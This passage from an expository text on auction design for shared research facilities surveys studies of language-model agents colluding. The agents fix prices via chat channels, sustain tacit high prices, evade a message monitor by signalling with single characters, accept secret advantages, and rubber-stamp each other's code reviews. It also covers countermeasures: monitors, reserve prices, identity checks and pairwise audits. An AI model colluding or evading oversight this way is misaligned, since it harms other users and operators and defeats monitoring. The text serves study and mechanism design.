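A strategyproof rule guarantees only that no bidder gains by misreporting alone. Consider the auction of two telescope nights again, with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each winner the value the others lose because it takes part. Laboratory A values the pair at 100 and a single night at nothing. This time B values one night at only 40, and C values one at 30. A should win, since 100 is more than the 70 that B and C would get from the two nights combined.

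| B reports | C reports | Winner | B pays | C pays | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | B and C | 70 | 0 | −30 | 30 |
| 40 | 100 | B and C | 0 | 60 | 40 | −30 |
| 100 | 100 | B and C | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 |

Either laboratory would lose 30 by exaggerating alone. If both report 100, they win and pay nothing, although A values the nights more than they do. Neither appears to make the others worse off, because its partner's reported 100 is already as much as A would have paid for both nights.

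Each lie lowers only the partner's price. If C goes back to reporting 30, it still gets its night free, while B pays 70 for a night worth 40. The two therefore have to trust each other, though neither would gain by breaking its promise.

A laboratory can get the benefits of collusion without having to trust a partner by registering twice. Suppose it wants both nights and values the pair at 70. Under its own name, it loses to A. If it poses as two laboratories that each value one night at 100, it wins both nights and pays nothing. AI agents make this easier, since one person can run ten of them almost as easily as one.

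Bidders with several identities are common in at least one real market. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied auctions in which companies bid to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In one day's records, they traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. Using several identities is lawful in that market. Judging by how often each identity led the bidding, the market was about as concentrated as one with 15 equal competitors, but grouping the identities by operator reduced that number to about four or five.

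### Taking turns

Laboratories that want the same session every week can also avoid competing by taking turns. Suppose the virus and battery laboratories each value every Thursday session at 40 credits, and the winner pays its own bid. If they compete, each has to bid almost 40, so the winner gains almost nothing. If they take turns, the laboratory whose week it is can bid 1 and gain 39.

Either laboratory could cheat by bidding 2 in the other's week. It would gain 38 immediately, but its rival would then compete every week from then on. Let δ be how much a gain next week is worth compared with the same gain today. Ignoring the tiny bids, cheating is worth 40, while keeping to the arrangement is worth

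40(δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + …) = 40δ / (1 − δ²)

This is more than 40 whenever δ is above about 0.62. A laboratory that expects to use the microscope for years would easily pass that threshold, but one about to leave might not. The arrangement also weakens as a known final session approaches, because there is less future cooperation to lose.

Taking turns is even easier in a second-price auction, because the rule that makes it safe for a single bidder to bid honestly also protects a rotation between two. The laboratory whose week it is can bid its full value of 40 and pay almost nothing as long as the other stays out. If the other laboratory cheated, it would have to pay 40 for a session worth 40 and would gain nothing.

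Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add that participants need to be able to see when someone has cheated, because otherwise they can't credibly threaten to retaliate. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) summarises earlier work by economists, who found that coordination is easier when participants are few and similar, meet often and can see what others do. Three laboratories bidding for twelve sessions a week on a shared microscope, with winning bids published, would meet all these conditions.

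### Traders who could send messages

Some agents collude openly when they have the chance. The online post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated market in which sellers' agents had the sole goal of maximising profit and could choose to use a chat channel. One proposed to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". According to the post, models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices, although their instructions didn't suggest it.

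In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference such a channel makes. Five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. In each round, every buyer could bid for one lot and every seller could name an asking price. Software matched bids with asking prices and set the sale price at the midpoint between them, much as in Erdogan and colleagues' auction. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In most versions of the experiment, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

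| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| GPT-4.1 with messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| The same, with a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| The same, under pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| The same, with both | $96.16 | $450 |
| GPT-4.1, facing buyers on two models | $91.44 | $603 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, facing buyers on two models | $88.63 | $536 |
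| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude, facing buyers on two models | $89.37 | $638 |

Messages raised the average price by almost $3 and brought the sellers' asking prices closer together. But the margins of error on the two averages overlap, and the sellers earned less in total with messages than without. The figures imply that they sold only slightly more than half as many lots with messages.

The monitor, another language model, read the sellers' messages. The sellers' instructions warned that anyone who colluded would lose their licence, and if the monitor found serious collusion, the software cut every later message to five characters. Prices fell, although some sellers kept signalling with single characters such as a downward arrow. To add pressure for profit, the sellers were sent a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents whose margins were too thin. This pressure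 pushed prices above $96 with or without the monitor. A laboratory that tells its agent to win by any means could weaken a facility's monitoring in the same way.

Mixing the models brought the price slightly below $90, but the mixed group earned the most. Claude's sellers compromised more readily with buyers, so more trades went through.

These prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. With five buyers and five sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would have balanced supply and demand, so $90 is a convention. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a market with a well-defined competitive outcome of six trades a round at $2.00. The agents couldn't send messages. In the last of five rounds, the average price was $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.82 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's agents averaged fewer than four trades in every round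 because they usually improved their offers by one cent at a time. Agrawal and colleagues had read one-cent price cuts as possible signals between sellers, but GPT-5.4's agents had the same habit with no sign of a cartel. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the competitive outcome, with about six trades at $2.13, though people in a 1962 experiment did better.

An agent's willingness to join a secret arrangement can also depend on how the arrangement is described. In Zeng and Rudzicz's *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents playing competitive games could accept a hidden advantage shared with one partner. Most models accepted even when the offer was described as unfair to the other players, and the few that refused became willing when the description was neutral. The researchers supplied the opportunity and nobody outside the game could be harmed,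 so the results don't show how often a laboratory's agent would seek a partner to collude with. They do suggest that an agent that refuses in one test may still collude when the offer is worded differently.

### Sellers who could only watch

Most of the evidence on tacit coordination comes from sellers setting prices. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that two agents told to maximise long-run profit soon charged well above the competitive price. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions said nothing about cooperating. When the researchers inserted worries about price wars into an agent's reasoning, prices rose further. The main result still held with GPT-5.2.

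Later experiments show that some changes weaken such coordination and others do not. In Keppo and colleagues' study, two patient agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10 percent when one agent focused only on the short term, and to 7 percent when one had less information about its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed the premium. Prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, but only 3 percent above it with five.

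In October 2026, Lee reported on markets of four sellers, each run by one of four developers' cheapest models using little or no reasoning. He measured the share of the extra profit available to a monopoly that the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 percent. Four copies of a DeepSeek model captured 24 percent, and half of their markets ended close to competition. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, but mostly because their prices drifted too high to be profitable.

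Using different models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92 percent, more than sellers in markets with only one of those models. With one seller from each developer, the figure was only 2 percent, and half the markets were near the competitive level. Gemini kept prices high in the mixed markets but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. The agent that sustains a collusive price may therefore not benefit most from it.

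Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the information an agent sees matters as much as the model it runs on. They studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw all past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high, leaving consumers with 15 percent of the possible gains. Other agents saw only summaries of their own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds they chose a spread of prices to draw from. These agents competed, leaving consumers with 95 percent.

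In further tests in a market with less direct competition, summarising the history cut the excess over competitive prices roughly in half, and so did hiding rivals' prices. But an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices sometimes learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. Asking for a spread of prices instead of a single price made little difference. Adding competitors doesn't always restore competition either, since in one run four agents that could see everything settled on the highest permitted price and stayed there.

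### Copies of one model

Two laboratories can reduce the operator's income without coordinating if their bids rise and fall together. Suppose their agents bid for a session in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and each agent's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The winning bid averages about 67 if the bids are independent, but 50 if they are always identical. Each agent's own bids look the same in both cases, so an auditor who examined one agent at a time could not detect the difference.

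Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 20 models from 19 developers, giving each model three sets of instructions. They removed the part of each bid that public information could explain and compared what was left. The average correlation was 0.053 between agents on the same model and almost exactly 0 between agents on different models, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in perfect step.

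That effect is small. In the example above, the operator would lose only about half a credit a session. The effect also varied among developers, and it disappeared when the researchers made the models' word choice more random, using a setting that is the default for many providers. An operator that gave every laboratory the same agent would still have reason to check for it.

### From high prices to low bids

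Users of a facility would collude by bidding too little rather than by charging too much. The closest evidence comes from auctions. Fish and colleagues found results similar to those of their pricing experiments when language models bid in first-price auctions. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* describes repeated auctions in which models decided when to accept a platform's offer of payment. Small groups held out for higher payments than competition would have allowed, without communicating, but larger groups competed.

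Colluding is harder for laboratories than for sellers in one respect, because laboratories must agree on who gets which time slot as well as on keeping bids low. Two sellers who charge the same high price can both find customers, but two laboratories that both bid 1 credit for Thursday can't both use the microscope. Few of these experiments tested whether agents can divide up the slots. Bandwidth is more like the sellers' case, because everyone who bids low can still get a share. The bandwidth agents that Yao and colleagues studied did learn to keep their bids low, though with a good deal of prompting.

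Who suffers from collusion also depends on whether the agents bid money or credits. A company that rents out processors loses income when bids are low, but an operator that issues credits loses nothing, and the harm falls on the other users. If the virus and battery laboratories take turns on four Thursdays, each spends 2 credits on its two sessions instead of about 80. Each can then use the roughly 78 credits it saved to outbid the plant laboratory on other days. If all three laboratories joined the arrangement, none would gain a credit advantage over the others, but a fixed rotation could still give Thursday to one laboratory while another's sample decayed.

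Where applicants judge one another's proposals, users could instead trade favourable reviews. In Naghizadeh and Liu's simulation, a friendly reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by nearly 30 percent and lost almost nothing. The small experiment by Liu and colleagues suggested that AI reviewers may also favour AI-written proposals without any agreement to do so.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on trading approvals. Pairs of agents checked each other's code under a rule that required them to see complete evidence, which was too long to send. They learned to approve the work anyway when rewarded for it, and most continued after the reward stopped. Replacing one agent didn't change the other's habits, but erasing both agents' memories did. The agents were ignoring an impossible rule rather than knowingly passing bad work, and once they could send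 the full evidence, they rejected faulty code almost every time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how long such a habit lasts than of whether reviewers would trade favours. Erasing an agent's memory to break the habit would also make it forget what its laboratory needs.

### What prevention costs

Sealed bids hide the information that tacit coordination depends on, but they don't stop a pair that has already agreed to lie, like B and C. Each partner would soon notice a broken promise, because everyone in the building can see who is using the microscope on Thursday. If the operator also hides past prices, honest agents will find it harder to spread 100 credits over a month. Some feedback may even increase competition. The simple learning programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) colluded in first-price auctions without feedback but competed harder when they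 were told the lowest bid that would have won.

A reserve price limits how much colluders can save. With a minimum of 35 a night, B and C would pay 70 for nights worth 70 to them, so their joint lie would gain them nothing. But if C is the only laboratory that wants a night, and values it at 30, the telescope stands idle. This reserve is in addition to any that the operator needs to discourage long bookings. To set it well, the operator also has to know roughly what the nights are worth, which the auction was supposed to reveal.

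*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites a well-known result in auction theory that attracting one more bidder raises income by more than setting the best possible reserve price does. The result assumes that bidders compete. Also, at an overbooked facility, admitting another user leaves less time for the existing ones.

Verified identities would stop a laboratory from posing as two, but the operator would have to decide what counts as one laboratory. Two groups may share a director and a grant but run separate experiments. A newcomer without the right documents might also have to wait. Verification can't stop two real laboratories from colluding.

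Limiting messages makes it harder for agents to collude explicitly, but it also blocks useful trades. Agents that can send only five characters can't negotiate a swap of microscope sessions for processor-hours. And banning messages within the booking system doesn't stop agents from communicating elsewhere.

Telling agents not to collude is easy but may achieve little. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared such an instruction with outside enforcement in simulated two-firm markets, and according to Lee, only enforcement reduced collusion. Enforcement requires records, and Bichler and colleagues suggest recording the model's version, instructions, inputs, memory and recommendations, and when a person overruled it. A laboratory might reasonably object, because those records could reveal its research plans and the most it was willing to pay.

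Auditors who compare pairs of bidders can find patterns that they would miss by examining each bidder alone, but some of those patterns will be innocent. In the Ethereum auctions, so many pairs of bidders moved together for ordinary reasons that Xu and colleagues could not design a sensitive test without making many false accusations. More data didn't help, because the honest bidders really did behave alike. Xu and colleagues recommend counting a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy from bids.

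Legitimate trades leave similar traces. If the virus laboratory never bids on Tuesdays and the battery laboratory never bids on Thursdays, they may be suppressing competition, they may have swapped sessions because each needed the other's day, or they may just have different timetables. An operator could ask laboratories to bid independently first and register any swaps afterwards, so that both would face the plant laboratory's bids before they traded. This would add some paperwork and delay.
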